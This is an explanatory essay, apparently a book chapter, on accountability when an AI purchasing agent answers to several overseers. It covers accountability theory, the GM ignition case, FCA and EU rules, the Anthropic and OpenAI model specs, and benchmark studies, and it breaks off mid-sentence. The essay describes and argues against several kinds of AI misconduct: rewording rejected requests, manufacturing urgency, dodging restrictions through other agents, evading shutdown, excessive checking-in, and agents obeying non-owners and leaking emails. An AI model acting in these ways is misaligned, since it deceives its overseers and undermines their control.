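Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum that public organisations answer to: politicians and voters, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and the wider public. These forums want different information and apply different standards, so one may approve of conduct that another condemns. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A company lawyer faces the same problem because she answers to her managers for speed and to her profession's disciplinary body for her advice.

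Jonathan Koppell studied what such demands can do to an organisation in a 2005 article on ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. He distinguished five meanings of accountability:

| Meaning | Question about the organisation |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Did it reveal the facts about its performance? |
| Liability | Did it face consequences? |
| Controllability | Did it do what its principal wanted? |
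| Responsibility | Did it follow the rules? |
| Responsiveness | Did it meet the needs of the people it serves? |

An organisation can fail by trying to be accountable in all five senses, because those senses sometimes require opposite actions. Suppose the chief executive wants the cooling units ordered by Friday, but company rules require a two-week security review, so the purchasing team can't satisfy both. After a critical audit, the team might apply every rule to the letter, then start skipping reviews when people complain about delays, until the next audit. Koppell called this kind of swinging back and forth "multiple accountabilities disorder".

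Bovens objects to such a broad concept. He argues that transparency is a means to accountability and responsiveness is a standard for judging conduct, so nobody can measure all five on one scale. The objection is fair as a point about definitions, but people may face incompatible demands whatever we call them. It is less clear how often such demands make organisations fail. Koppell examined one unusual organisation, and *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) describes the wider debate about too little or too much accountability as impressionistic and driven by events.

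### The problem of many hands

A forum has a different difficulty when many people contributed to the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands, and Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, analysed the excuses that officials use. Applied to the intrusion, the argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they helped cause it and acted knowingly and freely.
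2. Each person contributed little. The head of Finance gave one approval of three, and anyone else in her job would have given it too.
3. Each person knew little. Legal had read the contract but didn't understand the network, while the IT staff understood the network but never saw the contract.
4. Each person acted within a role. Operations had to keep the warehouse cool and followed the purchasing procedure it had.
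5. So nobody is responsible for the intrusion.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts the first premise but thinks the excuses in the next three are often weak. If the excuse that someone else would have done the same cleared the head of Finance, it would also clear anyone who might have replaced her, leaving nobody responsible.

Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary without any other sufficient action. If the head of Finance and her deputy can each approve an invoice alone, and both approve a bad one, neither approval is necessary, because the other is enough. But each would have been necessary if the other person had refused, so both count as causes. The excuse is even weaker for the cooling units, because the order needed all three signatures and any department could have stopped it.

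Describing the result precisely also helps identify who answers for it. Nobody at the company caused "the intrusion" alone, but a few identifiable people could have asked whether the units connected to the network. Thompson makes the same point about oil spills. It may be impossible to trace the whole environmental harm to one person, but easier to find out who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well.

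Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. A manager can still be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee exactly if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. If the company rewarded staff for fast purchases, their manager should have expected incomplete order forms.

Officials who say their role left them no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and we can judge his choice against the alternatives he had. The head of Finance couldn't redesign the purchasing procedure on the day of the order, but she could have asked for the full contract before signing.

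These replies still leave the harm out of proportion to the individual faults. Each department may have failed to ask a one-minute question, and the result was a $2 million loss. Thompson accepts that even after we assign individuals all the blame they deserve, a large disaster may exceed the sum of their faults.

### Whom to hold accountable

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to proceed when many people were involved:

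| Who answers | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | The forum doesn't have to untangle who did what. | Individuals may escape scrutiny. |
| The person at the top, who then questions those below | It is clear where to start. | She may have contributed little. |
| Any member, for the whole organisation | The forum can pick anyone. | It treats a clerk like the director who gave the order. |
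| Each person, for their own contribution | Sanctions can match conduct. | The forum has to establish each contribution. |

In his 1980 article, Thompson rejects the second and third approaches as distortions of responsibility and defends personal responsibility. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he adds that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" often suffers few consequences, and that the gesture can end the search for anyone else responsible. He does not object to fining an organisation as well as holding individuals responsible, but he objects to fining it alone, because that treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

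Responsibility doesn't have to be divided into shares, such as a third for each department. Under that scheme, ten approvers would carry a tenth each, and a company could reduce everyone's responsibility to almost nothing by adding approvers. If two guards each had to lock the same gate and both forgot, each failed completely, and neither failed less because the other also forgot. Thompson's criteria fit this view. A person either helped cause the result or didn't, and the degree of responsibility depends on what that person knew and could have done, so neither criterion depends on how many colleagues were also at fault.

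Some people are still more to blame than others. A manager who hid the remote access did worse than a lawyer who overlooked it. Compensation differs from blame because the customers should be repaid for their losses only once, however many people were at fault. Many legal systems therefore let an injured person claim the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who can then seek contributions from the rest.

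Thompson looks to the design of the process to deal with harm that individual faults don't account for. Looking only for the people who designed it badly brings back the problem of many hands, because procedures grow through many decisions and some of the designers have left. He proposes that after a failure, investigators separate individual mistakes from structural defects, then name people to monitor the structure from then on. If those people neglect the task, it will be clear who must answer for the next failure.

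Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 for reporting that agencies had not shared information or pooled analysis without identifying who should have done so. One of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart. That may be true, but Thompson replies that nobody can redesign a job without knowing which decisions its holder made and what alternatives were available. Investigators need to know this even if they don't want to punish anyone.

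The people who monitor the process need independence and knowledge, and Thompson admits that these can conflict. An overseer of the purchasing system learns most from colleagues in purchasing, but friendship with them may make her reluctant to report their mistakes. His proposal also adds another person to those already involved. Giving someone a duty doesn't ensure that they can perform it: the supervisor of AIG was responsible for overseeing the whole group and still failed.

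### Agreement without action at General Motors

General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to deal with a faulty ignition switch. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars, the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and the recall grew to about 2.6 million vehicles. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

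GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His 2014 report describes how an engineer approved the switch in 2002 although it turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. Colleagues who looked into the stalling treated it as an inconvenience to customers because they didn't realise that it also disabled the airbags. In 2006, the same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so investigators struggled to understand why newer cars behaved differently.

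Meanwhile, the problem passed through a series of committees. Valukas reported that managers spoke of a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then left without intending to carry it out. He also described a "GM salute", with arms crossed and fingers pointing at other people. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, which made it harder to find out who had decided what.

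GM dismissed 15 employees. Valukas found no evidence that the most senior executives had known about the defect earlier. Critics questioned this finding because GM had commissioned his report. The case fits Thompson's analysis fairly well, because Valukas could identify individual mistakes, including the 2002 approval, but none of them alone explains why the problem went unresolved for so long.

Departments that approve an agent's work can all agree that something needs checking without any of them checking it. Finance, Operations and Legal might all write "remote access to be checked" on an order and sign it, each expecting another department to do the checking. The software should treat that note as an unfinished task, with a named person and a deadline, and hold the order until that person reports back.

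### Who answers for an agent's work

With an AI agent, some of the important decisions come before any approver sees a request. Somebody chose the tools, wrote the routing table and decided what the software would do with actions that the table didn't mention. For the cooling units, accountability might look like this:

| Party | What it should answer for | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Each approver | Judging the question in their scope with reasonable care | Their manager |
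| The person who configured the agent | Its permissions, the routing and the default for unlisted actions | The owner of the purchasing process |
| The owner of the purchasing process | Looking for gaps and correcting known defects | Senior management |
| The deploying company | The purchase and its effects on customers | Customers, courts and regulators |
| The developer | Faults in the model and misleading claims about it | The deploying company, courts and regulators |

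These duties overlap, and one party's failure does not necessarily excuse another's. Suppose the agent left the remote access out of its summary. The developer may have to explain why the model omits such facts, but the company still has to explain why its approvers saw only a summary. The company's position would be worse if the developer had warned that summaries could be incomplete, and the developer's would be worse if it had promised complete ones.

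A company can't easily examine a model that it rents. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* reports that the regulator considers it challenging for financial firms to assess whether suppliers' AI fits the firms' own risk rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises firms that deliver a service through another company's model to clarify who is accountable at each point in the chain. A contract can settle who pays whom, but it generally doesn't remove a firm's duties to its customers or its regulator.

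### What current rules require

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it. They have to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in normal operation and under stress.

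The guidance also covers agents that customers use. A firm should work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Before accepting a payment ordered by an agent, the firm should consider what liabilities it would take on. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), separate advice for consumers describes several ways to delegate, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits.

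A developer can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider. If its agent arranges loans or gives financial advice, for example, it may need the FCA's authorisation.

Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that senior managers answer for the models in their own area. This combines Bovens' first two approaches, because both the firm as a whole and a named person near the top are accountable. It works best when an agent stays within one manager's area. If a bank's agent makes a payment under a contract that Legal approved, using software that Operations runs, three managers could each argue that the payment belongs to another's area. The bank would need to decide beforehand which of them answers for it.

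The FCA's Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, anticipates part of this difficulty. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes its scale of five human roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Accountability is harder to trace towards the observer end of the scale, where people set limits and monitor instead of doing the work. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, says the rules on senior managers will stay the same but expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), published six days before the new guidance, Rundle complains that the FCA's earlier findings on good practice revealed little about what it expects.

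The European Union's AI Act applies to many industries, but its main duties on human oversight cover only uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Buying cooling units would not normally count as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, usually the developers, to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also retain any logs they control for at least six months.

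Article 14 includes a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as by matching faces on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so one refusal can prevent action. This is dual control, since both people check the same match. EU or national law can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. The article doesn't divide accountability between the two people if both confirm a false match.

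The Act originally set these high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification and recruitment. A company should check the amended timetable before relying on either date.

### What an approval record should contain

A log that says "approved by Finance, 14:02" is little help to anyone investigating the intrusion. A useful record would let an investigator reconstruct what each person decided and what she could have known:

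- the exact version of the order, and the question that the approver had to answer
- the documents and summaries she saw
- her verdict, with its conditions and assumptions
- earlier rejections, and requests that nobody answered
- the routing rule that chose her, and who wrote it
- unfinished tasks, each with a named person and a deadline
- the person who must explain the order as a whole, and to whom

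The documents help determine whether ignorance is an excuse. If Legal received all 40 pages of the contract, it could have found the clause on remote access, but if the software showed Legal only the agent's summary, the person who configured the software has more to explain. Similarly, the routing rule shows whether Security missed a request or never received one.

Even a complete and accurate record can leave nobody answerable. Suppose it shows that Finance, Operations and Legal each did their job, that the routing table never mentioned network access, and that nobody was assigned to review the table. An investigator could then explain the intrusion in detail without finding anyone who had neglected a duty. The record provides information, but Bovens' definition of accountability also requires an actor with a duty to explain, and a forum that asks questions and can respond to poor answers.

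Records can even help people avoid those questions. An approver who expects blame may attach every document without reading any of them, just to show that she followed the procedure. Managers may treat three signatures as proof that the order was sound. To prevent this, the company could have someone outside the purchasing process pick a few completed orders each month and ask the approvers to explain their decisions. That person could have the power to suspend the approval rights of anyone who can't.

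The person who wrote the routing table may have left the company before the intrusion. The company can make explaining the table part of the job. A successor doesn't deserve blame for a mistake someone else made, but can still be responsible for finding out how it happened, reporting to the board and correcting the table.

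## What an agent should do when its overseers disagree

Even a company that keeps good records and names an owner for every rule will sometimes give its agent conflicting verdicts without saying how to resolve them. The agent then needs its own policy. To compare six possible policies, suppose Finance sends its condition for the cooling units on Monday, Operations on Tuesday and Legal on Wednesday.

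| Policy | What the agent does about the cooling units |
|---|---|
| Obey the highest rank | It gets no answer, because the three department heads have equal rank. |
| Obey the latest verdict | It keeps Legal's and Operations' conditions, drops Finance's and pays in advance. |
| Obey the most restrictive verdict | It observes all three conditions, so it orders nothing. |
| Weigh the arguments and choose | It breaks whichever condition it finds least convincing. |
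| Do only the uncontested part | It measures the site and prepares the paperwork but doesn't order. |
| Stop and escalate | It asks a manager over all three departments to choose. |

Obeying the most senior overseer is quick and predictable, and it leaves a senior person answerable for the choice. But that person may not know the most about the question. A chief executive, for example, outranks the company's lawyer without knowing more about contracts. A department that loses an argument can also look for someone senior to back its view.

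Following the latest verdict works when one person changes their mind, but with several people, the result depends on who replies last. If the same three replies had arrived in the opposite order, the agent would have kept Finance's and Operations' conditions, dropped Legal's and looked for another supplier.

Obeying the most restrictive verdict protects the company from an agent that looks for the most permissive reading of its instructions. This works well when one verdict is clearly stricter than another, as with spending limits of $150,000 and $180,000. But if one overseer requires payment on delivery and another requires delivery within ten days, neither verdict is stricter, and being cautious with the company's money may mean taking a big risk with its stock.

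An agent should not settle a dispute between Finance and Operations by weighing their arguments itself. The company appointed overseers because it didn't want the agent to make these decisions, and an agent that misunderstands the contract will weigh the arguments wrongly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for making models follow a chain of command. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions for everyone. An agent that picked between Finance and Operations would likewise bring its developer's training into a decision that its overseers should make. The agent may still have read more of the file than any overseer, and might notice that Finance's refusal relies on an old credit report. It can put its reasoning into a recommendation.

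An agent can keep work moving by doing the part nobody disputes, but that part may depend on the disputed one. Suppose the overseers disagree about installing new cooling units in a warehouse, but nobody objects to removing the old ones. If the agent has the old units removed and the company then rejects the new ones, the warehouse has no cooling. A safer test is whether the step would leave the company no worse off however the dispute ends. By that test, the agent can measure the site but should wait to have the old units removed.

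Escalation gives the decision to someone who can trade off one department's condition against another's, but it takes time and interrupts a manager. Anthropic lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault of overcautious models.

### Agents with several principals in law

The law has long dealt with human agents who serve more than one person. Section 3.16 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, allows two or more co-principals to appoint one agent for the same matter. It doesn't rank the principals. If two co-owners of a building share an agent, and one wants to sell while the other wants to keep it, the agent can't obey one without failing the other, so it is prudent to get a joint decision first.

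Finance, Operations and Legal, however, are parts of one principal, the company, rather than co-principals, so Section 8.09 fits them better. It requires an agent to stay within its authority and to comply with lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal designates. The agent therefore has to ask whom the company designated to decide each question. If Operations has no authority over payment terms, its message "just pay in advance" expresses what Operations wants but isn't an instruction from the company.

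That resolves disagreements in which one department has exceeded its scope, but not the original conflict over the cooling units, because each department set a condition on a matter it was entitled to judge.

These duties bind people and companies. Software isn't a legal person, so a company that wants its AI agent to behave like a good human agent has to build these duties into it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

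Anthropic names three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic itself, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though this is "not a strict hierarchy". If an operator's and a user's goals truly conflict, Claude should lean towards the operator, except where that would mean, for example, deceiving users to their detriment or keeping them from help they urgently need.

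In a purchasing system, the company would be the operator and the department heads would probably be users. The January 2026 version's section on principals doesn't cover two users with authority over different areas. But it lets an operator widen or narrow what users may change, so the company could tell Claude in its standing instructions that Finance decides payment terms and Legal decides contract terms.

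OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, assigns every instruction a level of authority:

1. root, for fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation
2. system, for other rules set by OpenAI
3. developer, for the business building the application
4. user
5. guideline, for defaults that the context can override

An instruction from a higher level overrides one from a lower level. Within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, so if three department heads all write to the agent as users, the agent follows the latest-verdict policy. Instructions in tool output, including verdicts from an approval tool, have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. A developer who connects an approval tool should therefore state what the tool's verdicts authorise and who may give them.

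OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so the rule about later instructions presumably still applies to overseers with equal authority.

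Some of the additions matter to an agent with several overseers. Mowshowitz reports a new note that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. For example, if Finance refuses a payment, the agent should not have another agent make it. The model should also flag when it disagrees with a decision or sees signs that oversight has been compromised. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, a new section on oversight says the model should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

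In the other direction, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he relays an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. A company worried about side effects such as the supplier's remote access should still write its own rule at developer level, so that one hurried user can't switch the protection off.

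Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Approvals that another agent passes on

Suppose a second AI agent handles the company's contracts and tells the purchasing agent, "Legal has approved." Anthropic asks Claude to treat what its subagents send back as information, along with any instructions inside emails, documents and search results. On that view, the purchasing agent has a report that Legal approved. The report may be accurate, but the contracts agent could have misread a comment, or Legal could have approved an earlier draft. Before paying $180,000, the purchasing agent should look for Legal's own entry in the approval record.

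Anthropic also asks Claude to be more cautious about requests that loosen its limits than about requests that tighten them. In its example, an operator has allowed Claude to swear, but a message in the user's turn, supposedly from the operator, asks it not to. Claude can comply without checking who wrote the message, because it would stop swearing even if the user asked.

An unverified "Finance says hold the payment" is enough reason for the purchasing agent to pause briefly and call Finance, but the agent should not act on an unverified "Finance says go ahead" until Finance confirms it. This rule only addresses doubt about who sent a message, so it is narrower than always obeying the most restrictive verdict. If both messages are genuine, the agent still has to settle the disagreement. An unchecked hold can also do damage, since a rival supplier could forge one to make the quotation expire.

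### Whether stopping is the safe default

Anthropic wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop. If Claude disagrees, it should say so but still comply. Anthropic's reasons are that stopping, which it calls the "null action", is rarely harmful, and that people's ability to stop an AI system is an important safety mechanism.

The second reason supports obeying an overseer who orders a stop, even when the order is a mistake, because a stop button that works only when the agent agrees gives overseers little control. It gives much less support to an agent that stops on its own because two overseers disagree. That agent has to rely on the first reason, that stopping is harmless, and whether this is true depends on the work.

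OpenAI's 2025 document makes inaction the default when two root-level principles conflict. Root-level rules are mostly prohibitions, and an agent can comply with any number of prohibitions by doing nothing, but it can't fulfill a duty to act that way. If Operations tells an agent to keep a vaccine store below 8°C and Finance tells it to cut electricity use by half, switching everything off satisfies only Finance.

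Waiting can also cost the company money, which illustrates Anthropic's general point that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Suppose the agent could pay a supplier $180,000 in advance now or wait two days for a manager, and there is a 5% chance that the supplier will take the money and deliver nothing. Waiting can save the company at most $9,000 on average (5% of $180,000). If the warehouse can manage with portable coolers at $400 a day, waiting costs $800 and the agent should wait. If the cooling has failed and $20,000 of stock spoils each day, waiting costs $40,000, which is more than it could save.

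The agent may not pay merely because its own calculations favour paying. An agent with that permission could get round any overseer by overestimating the cost of delay. The 1958 edition of the Restatement allowed a human agent to do what seemed necessary to prevent a substantial loss, but only in an unforeseen situation and when it was impracticable to reach the principal. That exception doesn't cover an agent that can easily reach its three department heads.

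The company can do better by granting emergency powers in advance and tying them to a condition the agent doesn't control. For example, if the warehouse thermometer stays above the limit for an hour, the agent may hire portable coolers for up to $5,000 without asking. That protects the stock while leaving the disputed purchase to people. It also follows OpenAI's guidance on side effects, which favours reversible actions in proportion to the goal, balanced against finishing the task quickly.

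"Stop" also needs a definition for each kind of work. If the agent hasn't placed an order yet, stopping means not placing it. If the agent controls the warehouse temperature, stopping should mean keeping the last setting that everyone accepted. Halfway through an installation, the safest stopping point may be an hour away, when the technicians have reconnected the old units.

### Candour towards every overseer

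An approval authorises what the approver understood. An agent that controls what each overseer knows largely controls their decisions too. Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires a human agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties. Anthropic asks that Claude basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and that it volunteer information people would want. For an agent with several overseers, these standards imply three more specific duties.

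The agent should give each overseer the same facts. For most orders, the same one-page summary with the full contract attached is enough, and the agent can add detail for each department. It should not tell Operations about the ten-day delivery and Finance about the discount while leaving both to find the advance payment on page 12 of the contract. Sometimes an overseer has a reason it can't share, such as a confidential lawsuit that Legal knows about. The Restatement doesn't require an agent to pass on a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else. The agent can then tell Finance that Legal has a reason it can't disclose, which is honest and lets Finance ask Legal directly.

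The agent should also disclose the other verdicts, including their conditions. For the cooling units, "Operations and Legal have approved" is true but misleading, because it omits two conditions that make Finance's condition impossible to meet. To keep the first verdicts independent, the agent should collect them all before showing them to everyone and asking whether anyone wants to change theirs.

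Finally, the agent should not reword a rejected request to win approval. Suppose Security rejects an order that includes "remote access for the supplier", and the agent resubmits the same order but calls the access a "manufacturer support package". If the agent had instead persuaded the supplier to remove the remote access, it would have a new request worth submitting. The agent can show what changed by sending the new version to the person who rejected the old one, with the rejection attached and the changes marked. If it thinks that person misunderstood the original request, it can say so.

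An agent can also mislead its overseers by pressuring them. Anthropic counts creating false urgency among the forms of manipulation that Claude should never use against users' interests. An agent should tell Finance that a quotation expires on Friday, but telling Finance that an answer is needed within the hour is manipulation if the agent only wants to finish the task.

### Hard cases

If Legal rejects the contract and the chief executive tells the agent to sign anyway, the right response depends on why Legal objected. The chief executive can usually accept a business risk, such as weak remedies for late delivery. But if signing would break the law, no one in the company can authorise it, and the Restatement's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. The agent would refuse to sign in both cases under the most-restrictive policy, and would sign in both under the highest-rank policy.

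Before acting on an override, the agent should confirm that the message is genuine and that the chief executive has read Legal's reasons. It should then tell Legal and record the decision as an override, because an entry reading "approved by Legal" would be false. If the company has given Legal the final say on that kind of question, the agent should point that out, and the chief executive would have to change the rule openly before overriding Legal.

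An overseer may not reply at all. For example, Legal has been silent for a week about an order whose quotation expires tomorrow. Legal approved the last 20 similar orders, so the agent might be 95% sure that it would approve this one too. Policies that compare verdicts don't help here, because Legal hasn't given one. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in OpenAI's new version that warns models against treating a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has made. The passage concerns what people would want on reflection, but the reasoning applies equally to an unanswered request. The agent should remind Legal, try the company's named deputy for Legal, and escalate while there is still time to decide. It can also ask the supplier to extend the quotation, which doesn't commit the company to anything.

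An approval may turn out to rest on incomplete facts. Suppose all the departments have approved the order, and the agent then finds the clause on remote access on page 30. It should hold the order and send the clause to the approvers and to whoever runs the network. It can't reopen every approval for every new fact, such as the delivery driver's name, because it would then never complete a purchase. A fact matters if it could reasonably change an approver's answer or if it reveals an effect that nobody has judged. If the agent is unsure whether a fact matters, it should ask, because an agent trying to finish a task has a reason to dismiss facts as unimportant. If it discovers the clause after ordering, it should tell the approvers at once and ask the supplier to leave the access switched off during installation.

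An overseer may also change its verdict partway through a task. The agent has ordered the units and paid a $60,000 deposit when Finance learns that the supplier is in trouble and withdraws its approval. The remaining $120,000 is due tomorrow. The latest verdict should count because Finance is revising its own decision on a question it is responsible for, so the agent should hold the payment. The contract still stands, though, so the agent should also report what it has already done, what the company can still cancel and what the delay will cost. If the contract charges $600 a day for late payment, holding the $120,000 for two days costs $1,200, which is cheap. If the supplier could cancel the order and keep the deposit after one missed payment, the agent needs to tell Finance and Legal before the deadline and get a decision the same day.

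These cases suggest using the policies in sequence:

1. Check that the overseers judged the same version and the same question.
2. Check whether the company has given one of them the final say.
3. Obey a stop from any overseer who has the right to order one, bringing the work to a safe state.
4. Continue with steps that leave the company no worse off however the dispute ends.
5. Show all the overseers the facts and each other's verdicts, and ask whether anyone will change theirs.
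6. If the conflict remains, escalate it to someone with authority over everyone involved.

Rank has a role in the second and last steps, and the agent's own judgement goes into the recommendation it sends with the last.

### The cooling units: a sample message

For the cooling units, the first two steps settle nothing. The departments saw the same order, and each has the final say on its own condition. Nobody has ordered a stop. The agent gets a quotation from another supplier and the price of portable coolers, neither of which commits the company to anything. It then shows the three departments the contract clause and one another's conditions, but none of them gives way. It writes to the managing director:

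> To: Managing director
> Copied to: Heads of Finance, Operations, Legal and IT
> Subject: Decision needed by noon on Friday: $180,000 cooling order
>
> Finance, Operations and Legal have each approved this order on one condition. I can't meet all three conditions, so I have not placed the order.
>
> - Finance requires payment on delivery.
> - Operations requires the units to arrive within ten days.
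> - Legal requires us to use the existing supplier contract, which provides ten-day delivery only if we pay in advance.
>
> All three have seen this list, and none wants to relax its condition. You could:
>
> A. Pay in advance, against Finance's condition. If the supplier fails to deliver, we could lose up to $180,000.
> B. Accept delivery in 30 days, against Operations' condition. Portable coolers for the extra 20 days would cost about $8,000.
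> C. Use another supplier, against Legal's condition. It offers ten-day delivery and payment on delivery for $195,000. Legal has not reviewed its contract.
>
> I suggest B, because its extra cost is small and we know it in advance. The head of Operations disagrees because she doubts portable coolers can protect the stock in a heatwave.
>
> Under A and B, the units would also give the supplier remote access to our network. No department has assessed this. I have sent the clause to the head of IT and will not order these units without her approval. I don't yet know whether the units in C have the same feature.
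>
> The current quotation expires at 5 pm on Friday. If I have no decision by noon, I will ask the supplier to extend it. I will not order anything in the meantime.

If the managing director replies "Fine, go ahead", she hasn't chosen an option, so the agent should ask which one she means. If she chooses B, the agent draws up a new version with 30-day delivery and records that she relaxed Operations' condition, not that Operations agreed. The agent then waits for the head of IT.

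## How AI agents handle conflicting and partial approvals today

To write a message like that one, an agent has to recognise whose instruction counts on each question, do what the overseers approved and nothing they rejected, and notice when their verdicts leave a choice that a person should make. Researchers mostly test these abilities separately, and current agents are much better at some than at others.

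### Recognising whose instruction counts

Yang and colleagues built a test called Muses-Bench, in which one agent serves several simulated users at a fictional company. Each user has a job title and an authority level from 1 to 10. In the part about instructions, the agent receives everyone's requests at once and lists which it accepts and which it refuses. A separate score measures whether it carries out the right requests. These come with conditions that are easy to check, such as a report of no more than 100 words.

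The selection score counts both kinds of mistake. It is twice the number of correctly accepted instructions, divided by the number the agent accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If an agent should accept four instructions, accepts five and gets three of them right, it scores 6/9, or 67%. These are the results for seven of the 26 models:

| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out |
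|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.8 | 57.9 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 68.2 | 88.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 |

The best models select almost perfectly, but conflict still makes them less accurate. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out users' requests correctly 94.2% of the time when the requests were compatible and 86.8% of the time when they conflicted, so its failure rate more than doubled. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell less, from 94.2% to 91.2%.

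The test's correct answers come from a ranking and the company's overall aims, so it doesn't cover cases where department heads each have the final say on a different subject. Yang and colleagues describe it as a test of compliance with explicit rules and leave cases where a user's weight depends on the task for later work.

Another part of Muses-Bench comes closer, because it gives equal weight to everyone who must attend a meeting. The agent must ask when they are available and find a time that suits them all. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding in 80.1% of cases. But a run that ends without a meeting time counts as a failure, so an agent gets no credit for discovering that no time works. For the cooling units, that was the most useful thing the agent could discover.

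An agent that recognises an unauthorised person once may not keep doing so. When simulated users repeatedly tried to get confidential data, Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting it fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for protecting the data but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it, so an overseer with a right to an answer might struggle to get one.

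The order of conflicting instructions can also affect which one a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 models with downloadable weights the same conflicting instructions in different positions. When two instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share dropped to between 23% and 63%. Software that pastes the departments' verdicts into one message could therefore favour whichever department it lists first. The study didn't include the leading closed models, so a company that uses one would need to test both orders to see whether the order affects its results.

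Outside simulations, there is evidence of a more basic problem, which is that agents follow requests from people who don't own them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), non-owners asked a group of working agents to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of these requests, handed over 124 email records, and refused only what looked openly suspicious.

### Carrying out a split verdict

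Suppose the company approves the purchase of the units but rejects the supplier's remote access. The agent must now buy the units and keep the network closed. Doing nothing would ignore the approval, and carrying out the whole original plan would ignore the rejection.

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) measures whether agents obey rejections and carry out approvals. It covers what happens after a second participant has answered, whereas the AuthorityLens study described earlier examined whether that participant has to agree. The audit counts a rejection as obeyed only if the rejected action never happens, so an agent that takes the action and later reverses it still fails. An approval succeeds only if the agent completes the action within a set number of turns, provided that the action is still possible and its conditions still hold.

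Deng and colleagues prepared 100 cases in a simulated online shop and ran each one twice per model, once with an approval and once with a rejection of the same action:

| Model | Approved actions completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models completed 293 of 300 approved actions and none of the 300 rejected ones. The second result means little without the first, because a program that never acted would also have obeyed every rejection.

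In one of the seven failures, GPT-6.1-Sol carried out one cancellation and then asked again about another that the customer had already approved. In a second, it found a price difference and asked whether the customer still agreed, as a careful agent arguably should. In a follow-up, restating the exact approved actions in the prompt raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150, but the gain came from only three tasks. The same change didn't clearly help Claude Haiku 5.5.

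The software around the models did worse:

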